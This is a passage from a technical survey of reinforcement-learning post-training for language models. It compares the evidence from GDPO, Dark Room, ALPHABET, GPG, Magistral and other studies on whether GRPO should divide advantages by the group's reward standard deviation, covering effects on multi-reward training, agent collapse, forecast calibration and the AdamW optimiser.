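Replacing the mean with the median, or another statistic that resists outliers, does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues show that if each advantage is the reward's difference from some reference, divided by a shared number, then either the outlier's advantage grows without limit or the contrast among the other responses vanishes. Centring alone leads to the first outcome, giving the outlier in the example an advantage of 7.2.

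Their method avoids both by compressing large differences before it normalises them. A difference $u$ from the reference becomes

$$\chi(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1 + (u/\kappa)^2}}$$

which is close to $u$ when $u$ is small and never exceeds $\kappa$ in magnitude. With a reference of 0.5 and $\kappa = 1$, the four advantages after the change would be −0.55, −0.19, 0.19 and 1.90, so the ordinary responses remain distinguishable. The cost is that a smaller $\kappa$ also compresses large differences that are real.

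### Several rewards added together

Trainers who want more than correct answers usually add up several rewards and standardise the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this can give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. Suppose each of two responses in a group can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If one response earns nothing, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one point or two, using the paper's standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$.

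GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) standardises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. With two responses and two rewards, a response gets 0.71 if it scores higher than the other on one reward and ties on the second, and 1.41 if it scores higher on both. GDPO then standardises the sums over the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

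When every response in a group has the same total reward, GDPO can sometimes separate them if there are three or more rewards, but never if there are two equally weighted ones. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO can separate responses whose totals are equal, but their example doesn't show this. In it, three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, because the second reward is exactly 1 minus the first and the standardised values cancel.

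Separate standardisation also changes how much each reward counts. In the paper's main experiment, which trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call external software tools, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. If half the responses in a group score −3 for correctness and half score 3, and the group is also evenly split between 0 and 1 for format, correctness has six times as much influence as format on the advantages under GRPO and the same influence under GDPO.

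The models trained for 100 steps with four responses per question. This table gives average results over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use:

| Model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Before training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO without the division | 29.3 | 0 |
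| 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 billion parameters | Before training | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures. The run without the division had accuracy close to GRPO's, but none of its responses had the required format. Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to unstable training.

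The ranges of the two rewards suggest a more specific explanation, which the paper does not test. If the responses in a group are equally correct but only half have the right format, centring alone gives them advantages of ±0.5. A group split evenly between the best and worst correctness rewards gets ±3, so correctness can outweigh format across the batch. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives ±1 in both cases. Here, amplifying small differences may have taught the model the format.

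GDPO can also outperform GRPO when the rewards have equal ranges. In a mathematics experiment, a correct answer and a response of at most 4,000 tokens each earned one point. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% on AIME problems after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO, with 6.5% and 10.8% of responses over the limit. Before training, it had scored 29.8%, with 91.5% of responses over the limit, so GDPO shortened the responses with almost no loss of accuracy. The differences between the methods were smaller for two larger models, and GRPO was slightly ahead on a few benchmarks.

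Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly affected how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. With GRPO, this is partly because when every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by length, and standardisation cancels the weight, so a short wrong answer gets the same advantage at any weight above zero. This can't be the whole explanation, because the weights don't cancel in GDPO, and lowering the length weight had little effect there either. Liu and colleagues think training favours the length reward because it is much easier to earn than the correctness reward.

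Giving the length reward only to correct answers was more effective. A group of wrong answers then has no reward differences for normalisation to amplify. With this rule, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO, although more responses exceeded the length limit.

### Agents that learned to be predictable

The most severe failure occurred when a small extra reward became the only difference between failed attempts. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands. Completing a task within 50 steps earned 10 points and failing earned none. Because success was rare at first, Wang added a reward at each step for predicting what the agent would observe next, such as its location and whether it would see any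 objects. With $\Phi_t$ as the accuracy of the prediction at step $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was

$$\lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

Over a whole attempt, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$, which has magnitude at most 0.1. The extra reward can therefore change an attempt's total by at most 1% of the reward for success.

Standardisation removes that protection. When all four attempts in a group fail, they all get the same task reward. Apart from a small penalty for invalid actions, only the prediction reward varies, so dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels $\lambda$ and gives prediction full weight.

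The training software made the effect stronger by treating each step as a separate sample. It computed the mean and standard deviation over all the steps of a group's four attempts, up to 200 values, which raises the largest possible advantage from 1.5 to about 14. In groups where every attempt failed, the advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 when Wang removed the division by the standard deviation. Varying $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.1 did not consistently change their size, and success fell to 1% or less in every case.

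For the 4-billion-parameter model, Wang changed the prediction reward and the division separately. The final models had these success rates on 140 games:

| Prediction reward | Division by the standard deviation | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 42.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 |
| Yes | Yes, without groups where every attempt failed | 40.7 |
| Yes | No | 52.9 |
| No | No | 57.9 |

The models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters also fell to 0% with both the prediction reward and the division, compared with 17.9% and 45.0% without the prediction reward. The collapsed agents predicted their observations perfectly, but they used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. The paper's title refers to the old puzzle of why organisms don't stay in a dark room if, as some theories say, they try to minimise surprise.

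This result does not follow from the earlier analysis of 0/1 rewards, where groups with only failures contribute nothing. A tiny extra reward gives these groups full weight. The process then reinforces itself, because as the policy learns to be more predictable, it fails more often, and more groups train it only to predict. No run recovered, either with 120 further steps of training or when the division was removed after the collapse.

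Amplified noise was also harmful, but less so. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance, the agent's success rate was 23.4% over the last validation tests, about 26 percentage points below the baseline on the same tests. The agent did not collapse completely, probably because it could not learn to control the random reward.

Two other results help locate the cause. REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, did not collapse with the same prediction reward. A method modelled on GDPO also avoided collapse, but its two runs reached 27.9% and 32.1%, below their baselines of 42.9% and 40.7%. This method standardises the prediction reward separately, which limits that reward's influence but still amplifies small differences in it.

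The failure also occurred on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In its smaller version, the 4-billion-parameter model's success fell from 60.4% to 1.0%. Without the division, success was 59.4%. Most of these comparisons rest on one run each, and all use Qwen3 models and the same kind of prediction reward. The collapses are too large and too regular to be chance, but smaller differences, such as 52.9% versus 57.9%, may be due to chance.

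### Forecasts that became too confident

The division can also change which answer the policy learns to give. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to forecast events. The model searches an archive of news articles and reports a probability for each possible outcome. Its reward comes from a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. One such rule is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the outcomes (1 for the one that happened and 0 for the others). Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the score.

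A small example shows how the division undermines this rule. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a group contains two forecasts, one of 70% and one of 90%. They are equally far from the truth, so training should favour neither. The 90% forecast gets these advantages:

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Advantage of 90%, centring | Advantage of 90%, standardisation |
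|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.8 | −0.18 | −0.02 | +0.08 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.2 | −0.98 | −1.62 | −0.32 | −1 |

With centring alone, the more confident forecast has an advantage of +0.08 in the 80% of cases where it is right and −0.32 in the 20% where it is wrong, so its average advantage is 0.8 × 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.32 = 0. Standardisation changes these advantages to +1 and −1, so the average becomes +0.6 and training favours overconfidence.

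Ye and colleagues prove a general version for very large groups, extending earlier work by Bereket and Leskovec on yes-or-no events. Let $q_k$ be the true probability of outcome $k$, given the evidence the model has found, and let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the forecasts' rewards if $k$ happens. The update then pushes the forecasts towards probabilities proportional to

$$\frac{q_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

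where $\epsilon$ is the small constant in the denominator. If all the forecasts are close to 80% and that is the true chance, the rewards vary about four times as much when the event fails to happen. The effective target is then about 94%. As the forecasts move towards it, the two spreads become more unequal and the target rises further. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes.

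To test this, the researchers trained the model with and without the division, using 16 responses per group. They did this once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. These are the Brier scores on Forecast-Dojo, a benchmark of events that took place after the training period:

| Reward in training | With the division | Without the division |
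|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. About half of the gap in the first row comes from invalid outputs, which receive the worst possible score. There were 121 among 3,188 forecasts with the division and three without it. Invalid outputs affect the second row less, with 10 and 13 in the two runs. On forecasts that were valid in both runs, removing the division still improved the scores significantly, but the accuracy of the most likely outcome did not differ significantly. The models trained with the division were more confident, and their stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies less well.

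With 0/1 rewards, the division changes only the size of a question's expected update, not its direction, so this failure doesn't appear in the analysis of that case. In forecasting, the divisor can differ between outcomes, and the same forecast can score well under one outcome and poorly under another. Dividing therefore changes how much each possible outcome counts towards the question's expected update, which can change the update's direction. The damage may not show up on a benchmark that counts only correct answers, because a forecaster that says 99% instead of 80% still picks the same outcome.

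## Experiments that keep, change or remove the division

The case against dividing by the group's standard deviation is weaker for right-or-wrong rewards than for forecasting, and there is a theoretical argument for the division. Most experiments have found small differences, some favouring the division and others favouring its removal. Many of them changed the overall size of the updates as well as the weighting of the questions.

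### A separate step size for each question

Gradient ascent follows the slope at the current parameters, and curvature measures how fast that slope changes as the parameters move. If a function's curvature never exceeds $L$, a standard safe step is $1/L$ times the gradient, so lower curvature allows longer steps. When a policy is trained on many questions, its solve rate on each question is a separate objective, and these objectives can differ in curvature.

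*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* links this curvature to the variance of the rewards. The paper models the policy as a softmax over a fixed list of responses, with logits that are linear in the parameters, and assumes that each question has exactly one correct response. The curvature of question $i$'s solve rate $p_i$ then satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla^2 p_i(\theta) \rVert \le 4X^2\, p_i(1-p_i)$$

where $X$ is a constant that depends on how the model represents the responses. The limit is $X^2$ at a solve rate of 50% and only $0.19X^2$ at 5%. A question that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves can therefore take a longer step, and dividing by a small standard deviation provides one.

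This bound contains the variance, but GRPO divides by its square root, the standard deviation $\sigma$. The paper justifies this by arguing that the curvature can rise during the step. It proves a looser limit, proportional to $\sigma$, that holds throughout a small region around the current parameters, and GRPO's step stays inside that region. However, a lemma in the appendix shows that a step of fixed length can change the variance by at most a fixed factor, so the same reasoning would justify dividing by the variance, the stronger rescaling tested in *DisCO*. The curvature argument is a reason to give extreme questions longer steps, but not for choosing the standard deviation as the divisor.

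The main theorem compares upper limits on the size of the gradient that remains after $T$ steps. GRPO's limit equals that of the plain policy gradient multiplied by

$$C(T) = \tfrac{5}{2} \times \text{the average standard deviation over questions and steps}$$

GRPO has the better guarantee when the average, $C(T)$, is below 0.4, the standard deviation at a solve rate of 20% or 80%. In the training runs, $C(T)$ ended between 0.28 and 0.47. The two guarantees use different learning rates, $1/X^2$ for the plain gradient and $2/(5X^2)$ for GRPO. After the division by $\sigma$, GRPO takes the longer step exactly when $\sigma$ is below 0.4, so its theoretical advantage comes from taking longer steps where the curvature allows them.

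The theorem also requires exact gradients, and the gradients of different questions must be at right angles so that a step for one question leaves the others unchanged. On GSM8K, the gradients were nearly at right angles at the start of training but became increasingly coupled. The researchers also tested the link between curvature and reward variance, using Fisher information as a stand-in for curvature because it is easier to compute. Its correlation with reward variance was 0.41 at the same checkpoint and close to zero across different checkpoints. This agrees with the theory, though 0.41 is a modest correlation for a quantity that is supposed to set the step size.

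The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K for 500 steps with eight responses per question. Every method subtracted the group's mean, and only the divisor differed. These are the final accuracies, in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| Batch's standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
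| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

The methods rank in the same order in all three columns, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.4 to 1.5 points. The methods performed similarly for the first 100 steps. The researchers attribute this to the mixed groups having similar solve rates early on, which made their divisors almost equal. By step 300, GRPO led centring alone by about 7 points on the hard questions, and the lead then narrowed.

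The middle row complicates the curvature account. A batch-wide divisor is the same for every question in an update, so it can't adapt the step to each question. Yet it produced between 38% and 48% of GRPO's gain over centring alone. That part of the gain must come from changes in the overall size of updates during training, or from chance.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results depended on the training questions. After training on the harder levels of MATH, GRPO finished about 2 points ahead of the batch-wide divisor and 6 points ahead of centring alone on AMC problems, but each method had only one run. With 256 training questions from all levels and three runs per method, accuracy on those questions late in training was 85.9% for GRPO, 85.4% for the batch-wide divisor and 86.1% for centring alone. The spread between runs was 0.6 points, so these figures are indistinguishable. The model could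 solve 68% of those questions before training, which left few groups with both correct and incorrect responses, and these groups had similar solve rates.

### Choosing questions by their standard deviation

The gradients do not stay at right angles, so *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* also proposes IS-GRPO (importance-sampling GRPO), whose convergence proof doesn't require them to. IS-GRPO keeps the division but draws questions in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards, while GRPO draws them uniformly. A question with a solve rate of 5% comes up 44% as often as one with a solve rate of 50%, but the division gives its gradient 2.3 times the weight. The two factors cancel, which removes the difficulty weighting, so the average update points in the same direction as the gradient of the average solve rate. IS-GRPO also generates fewer responses to questions that yield little gradient.

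The true standard deviations are unknown, so the trainer keeps an estimate for each question. It starts at ½, the highest possible value, and moves a tenth of the way towards the latest group's standard deviation whenever the question comes up.

On the 256 MATH questions, IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, one point above centring alone. At step 50 its lead was 3.5 points, and the spread between runs was 2.3. It uses the same division as GRPO, so its lead over GRPO must come from the choice of questions. Like dynamic sampling, it avoids unanimous groups, but it doesn't generate extra responses and throw them away. However, a hard question will rarely come up again after several groups of wrong answers, even if the policy can now solve it.

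### One divisor for the whole batch

TRL's compromise between GRPO and centring alone subtracts each group's mean but uses one divisor for the whole batch. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls this two-step normalisation.

In a batch of two groups of eight, where one group has a single correct response and the other has four, the standard deviation of all 16 rewards is 0.46. Subtracting each group's mean and dividing by this value gives the single correct response an advantage of 1.89 and each correct response in the evenly split group an advantage of 1.08. The ratio between them is 1.75, the same as with centring alone, because both are divided by the same number.

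The multiplier has no useful upper limit when the divisor is the batch's standard deviation. If 98% of the responses in a large batch are correct, the standard deviation is 0.14 and the multiplier is about 7. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a multiplier of at most about 3 in groups of eight.

*REINFORCE++* (2025) goes further in its basic form, which samples one response per question and standardises with both the mean and the standard deviation of the whole batch. Using a batch mean with groups would give all correct responses in the batch the same advantage, however hard their questions were. Responses to a question that the policy always solves would receive a positive advantage every time. On average those updates cancel, but they add noise that the group's own mean would have removed.

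*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compared standardising rewards within each group, standardising them over the batch, and not normalising them. The experiments used Qwen3 base models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, sampled eight responses to each of 128 questions, and tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks. With rewards of 0 and 1, group standardisation gave higher and steadier accuracy than the other two methods on both models. Training with batch standardisation sometimes collapsed when the mix of correct and wrong responses was very uneven.

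When the researchers changed the rewards to −1 and 1, batch standardisation worked well on the 4-billion-parameter model. They conclude that the method is sensitive to reward scale. But standardisation gives the same advantages for these rewards as for the original ones, so something else must have differed between the runs. It could have been chance, or some responses may have received the same reward under both schemes.

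In another test, they removed the standard deviation from batch normalisation. This made training more stable and accurate on easy questions and had little effect on hard ones. On the easy data, the policy soon answered almost everything correctly, so the rewards hardly varied and dividing by their shrinking standard deviation produced very large gradients. The group's divisor can't shrink in the same way, so this result is consistent with the gain from using it on the easy half of GSM8K.

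Finally, Liu and colleagues kept the group's mean and changed only the divisor. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked clearly better than dividing by the group's on both models. Since batch standardisation had done worse than group standardisation in the earlier test, the batch mean was probably the cause. They combined the group mean and the batch divisor with token-level averaging as Lite PPO, which outperformed GRPO and DAPO.

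Larger projects found smaller differences. For its reasoning models, the French AI company Mistral tried dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by a batch-wide one, and no normalisation. *Magistral* (2025) reports no significant effect on benchmark scores or on the growth in response length, and Mistral chose the batch-wide version. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared the same three options with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, as part of a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. All three performed similarly, and the team also chose the batch-wide version because it was marginally better.

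Khatri and colleagues fit a curve to each training run to separate how fast accuracy rises from the ceiling it approaches. They found that normalisation mainly affects the speed. Other details mattered far more, such as computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, which raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%.

PPO, which gets its advantages from a critic, has the same problem when the batch divisor shrinks. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), removing batch normalisation of the advantages left the training reward about the same and improved accuracy on the 2025 AIME. As the policy approached the maximum reward, the remaining advantages became small, and normalisation spread them over an increasingly wide range. Subtracting the batch mean also made some small positive advantages negative.

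### Removing only the division

The original test of Dr. GRPO removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation together, so it can't show what the standard deviation contributes. Hou's runs with a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K separate the two changes. One variant only replaces the length division with a constant, while Dr. GRPO also drops the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in its two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. But two runs of the same variant could differ by 1.8 points, as much as the larger lead, and standard GRPO had only one training run of that length.

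Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *GPG*, found a small difference in the other direction. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30.9 |
| GRPO | 43.7 |
| Dr. GRPO, rerun with its released code | 43.7 |
| GPG with centring alone | 43.9 |
| GPG with the group's standard deviation | 45.3 |
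| GPG with centring, rescaled for unanimous groups | 47.8 |

Group Policy Gradient (GPG) drops clipping and the KL penalty, so the fourth and fifth rows isolate the effect of the division. Chu and colleagues say that Dr. GRPO did not significantly outperform GRPO, and the two had the same average in their rerun.

The method in the last row uses centring and also multiplies each batch's gradient by $B/(B-M)$, where $M$ of the $B$ examples belong to unanimous groups. This factor varied between 1.5 and 4 during training. It improved accuracy more than the division did, without changing the relative weights of questions within a batch. Chu and colleagues suggest that the division helps for a similar reason, by partly making up for gradients that have become too small. If so, the division's 1.4-point gain is weak evidence about whether it helps to weight hard and easy questions more heavily.

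Both gains also come from a few problems. With the division, the model's score on AMC23 rose from 52.5% to 60%, which is three more of the 40 problems solved. Without that increase, the average would have fallen slightly. Most of the 3.9-point gain from rescaling comes from solving four more problems on AMC23 and two more on the 2024 AIME.

Removing the division has helped more consistently when rewards are graded, as in forecasting, though not in GDPO's tool-use experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to attach a confidence score to each sentence it wrote. A score is faithful if it matches how consistently the model makes the same claim when it answers the question again. Average faithfulness over ten datasets was 0.72 with the division and 0.78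 without it, on a scale where 0.5 means the scores are uninformative and 1 means they match perfectly.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar comparison on open-ended tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the policy and a larger Qwen model as the grader. The reward rose faster and peaked higher without the division. The comparison measures success by the same kind of reward used to train the policy, so it doesn't show that people would prefer the responses.

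*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested removing the division with two types of reward. With a learned reward model, removing it improved win rates on two chat benchmarks and made the responses more varied, but with sparse, reliable rewards it had little effect. The paper attributes the difference to random error in the reward model's scores.

### Smaller updates and the AdamW optimiser

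Removing the division also makes the advantages smaller, by a factor of 2 to 3 in groups of eight with right-or-wrong rewards. Under plain gradient ascent at the same learning rate, a run without the division would take steps between a third and a half as long. A difference in accuracy could therefore come entirely from step length rather than from the weighting of questions.

When rewards are on a larger scale, removing the division can instead make the advantages larger. In the study of confidence scores, faithfulness had a weight of 12 in the total reward. If the faithfulness scores in a group had a standard deviation of 0.2, that part of the reward alone would have a standard deviation of 2.4, and removing the division would make the advantages about 2.4 times as large. The comparison covered two learning rates, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that a badly chosen learning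 rate explains the gain.

The best way to separate the effect of the division from that of step size is to tune the learning rate separately for each method. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* tests five learning rates per method in its 1.5-billion-parameter experiments. It reports every method at the rate that suited centring alone, which should favour centring if it favours any method, and finds similar results when each method uses its own best rate. The gain it reports from the division is therefore harder to dismiss as an effect of step size.

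The usual optimiser for these models, AdamW, removes much of the problem. It does not use the gradient directly. For each parameter, it keeps a running average $\hat{m}$ of recent gradients and another, $\hat{v}$, of their squares, and changes the parameter by

$$\eta\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. (AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, which does not depend on the gradient.) Multiplying every gradient by 3 triples both $\hat{m}$ and $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$, so the factor cancels. Fontana and colleagues prove that rescaling all rewards by a constant leaves AdamW's updates unchanged if there is no KL penalty and $\epsilon$ is negligible.

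In Hou's experiments, accuracy depended strongly on the learning rate. It was 52.6% at the chosen rate of 0.00001 and 45.4% at about a third of that rate. At three times the rate, it peaked at 47.8% and then fell to 37.2%. If removing the division had worked like cutting the learning rate to between a third and a half of its value, Dr. GRPO should have lost several points. It lost none, as expected if the optimiser absorbed the change in scale.

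The same property may help when the checker makes mistakes. Hou flipped 10% of the verdicts at random, which reduces the expected difference in reward between a correct and a wrong response from 1 to 0.8. The two runs with flipped verdicts kept 91% and 106% of the gain from training with an accurate checker. Hou credits both the division and the optimiser with cancelling the reduction. The division can't do it alone, because at a solve rate of 50% flipping verdicts leaves the standard deviation at 0.5, and the expected advantage of a correct response still falls from 1 to 0.8. AdamW can cancel such a factor when it is the same for all questions.

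Even with AdamW, the division changes the relative weights of questions within a batch, by a factor of up to 1.5 in groups of eight. The debate over difficulty weighting is about this effect. AdamW also only partly cancels a multiplier that changes during training, because $\hat{v}$ averages over many past steps. With the common setting it averages over about 1,000 steps, which is longer than many of these runs. If groups become more lopsided as the policy improves, the division makes later gradients larger relative to earlier ones, and AdamW adjusts slowly. This could explain why a batch-wide divisor beat centring alone at 1.5 billion parameters, and why GPG gained from a rescaling factor that varied from batch to batch.

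A KL penalty also breaks the cancellation, because removing the division shrinks the reward part of the gradient but not the penalty part. For a group of eight with right-or-wrong rewards, a penalty coefficient of 0.04 without the division is as strong, relative to the reward part, as one between 0.08 and 0.12 with it. At the same coefficient, a run without the division therefore holds the policy more strongly to its reference model than a run with it.

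The value of $\epsilon$ can matter too. PyTorch's default is $10^{-8}$, but Fontana and colleagues note that some reinforcement-learning code uses $10^{-5}$. Suppose a parameter's gradients have a typical size of $10^{-6}$. Dividing them by 3 shortens the step by about 2% with the default $\epsilon$. With the larger value, it shortens the step by a factor of 2.8, almost as much as under plain gradient ascent. Papers often leave $\epsilon$ out of their lists of settings, so readers may not be able to tell which case applies.

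### Current practice

Developers have not settled on one rule for dividing by the standard deviation. Fontana and colleagues compare the objectives of ten GRPO-style methods. DeepSeek introduced the division in 2024, but the version of GRPO it used for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, omits it while still dividing by response length. The widely used methods DAPO, GSPO (from Alibaba's Qwen team) and CISPO (from the Chinese company MiniMax) still divide by the group's standard deviation. Mistral's Magistral and the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend divide by the batch's standard deviation instead.

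*CUA-Gym* (2026), a project that trains agents to operate a computer, omits the division for Qwen3.5 models with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. Its rewards are graded but lie between 0 and 1, so they need no further scaling, and the developers wanted to avoid magnifying noise in groups with nearly equal rewards.

Because verl and TRL leave the choice to the user, two projects that both report using GRPO may weight the same responses differently.

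The table lists the main comparisons. Where an arrow joins two values, the first is the result with the division and the second is without it.

| Study | Model | Task | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K, hard questions | Group divisor removed | 87.1% → 84.2% |
| *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, training questions | Group divisor removed | 85.9% → 86.1% |
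| Chu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five mathematics benchmarks | Group divisor removed | 45.3% → 43.9% |
| Hou | OLMo-2 1B | GSM8K | Group and length divisors removed | 52.6% → 52.9% and 54.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, *Tricks or Traps?* | Qwen3-4B-Base and 8B-Base | Six mathematics benchmarks | Group divisor replaced by batch divisor | Higher accuracy |
| *Magistral* | Mistral models | Reasoning | Group, batch or no divisor | No significant difference |
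| Khatri and colleagues | 8-billion-parameter model | Mathematics | Group, batch or no divisor | Similar; batch marginally better |
| Liu and colleagues, confidence scores | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Faithful confidence, ten datasets | Group divisor removed | 0.72 → 0.78 |
| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Open-ended tasks | Group divisor removed | Faster improvement, higher peak reward |
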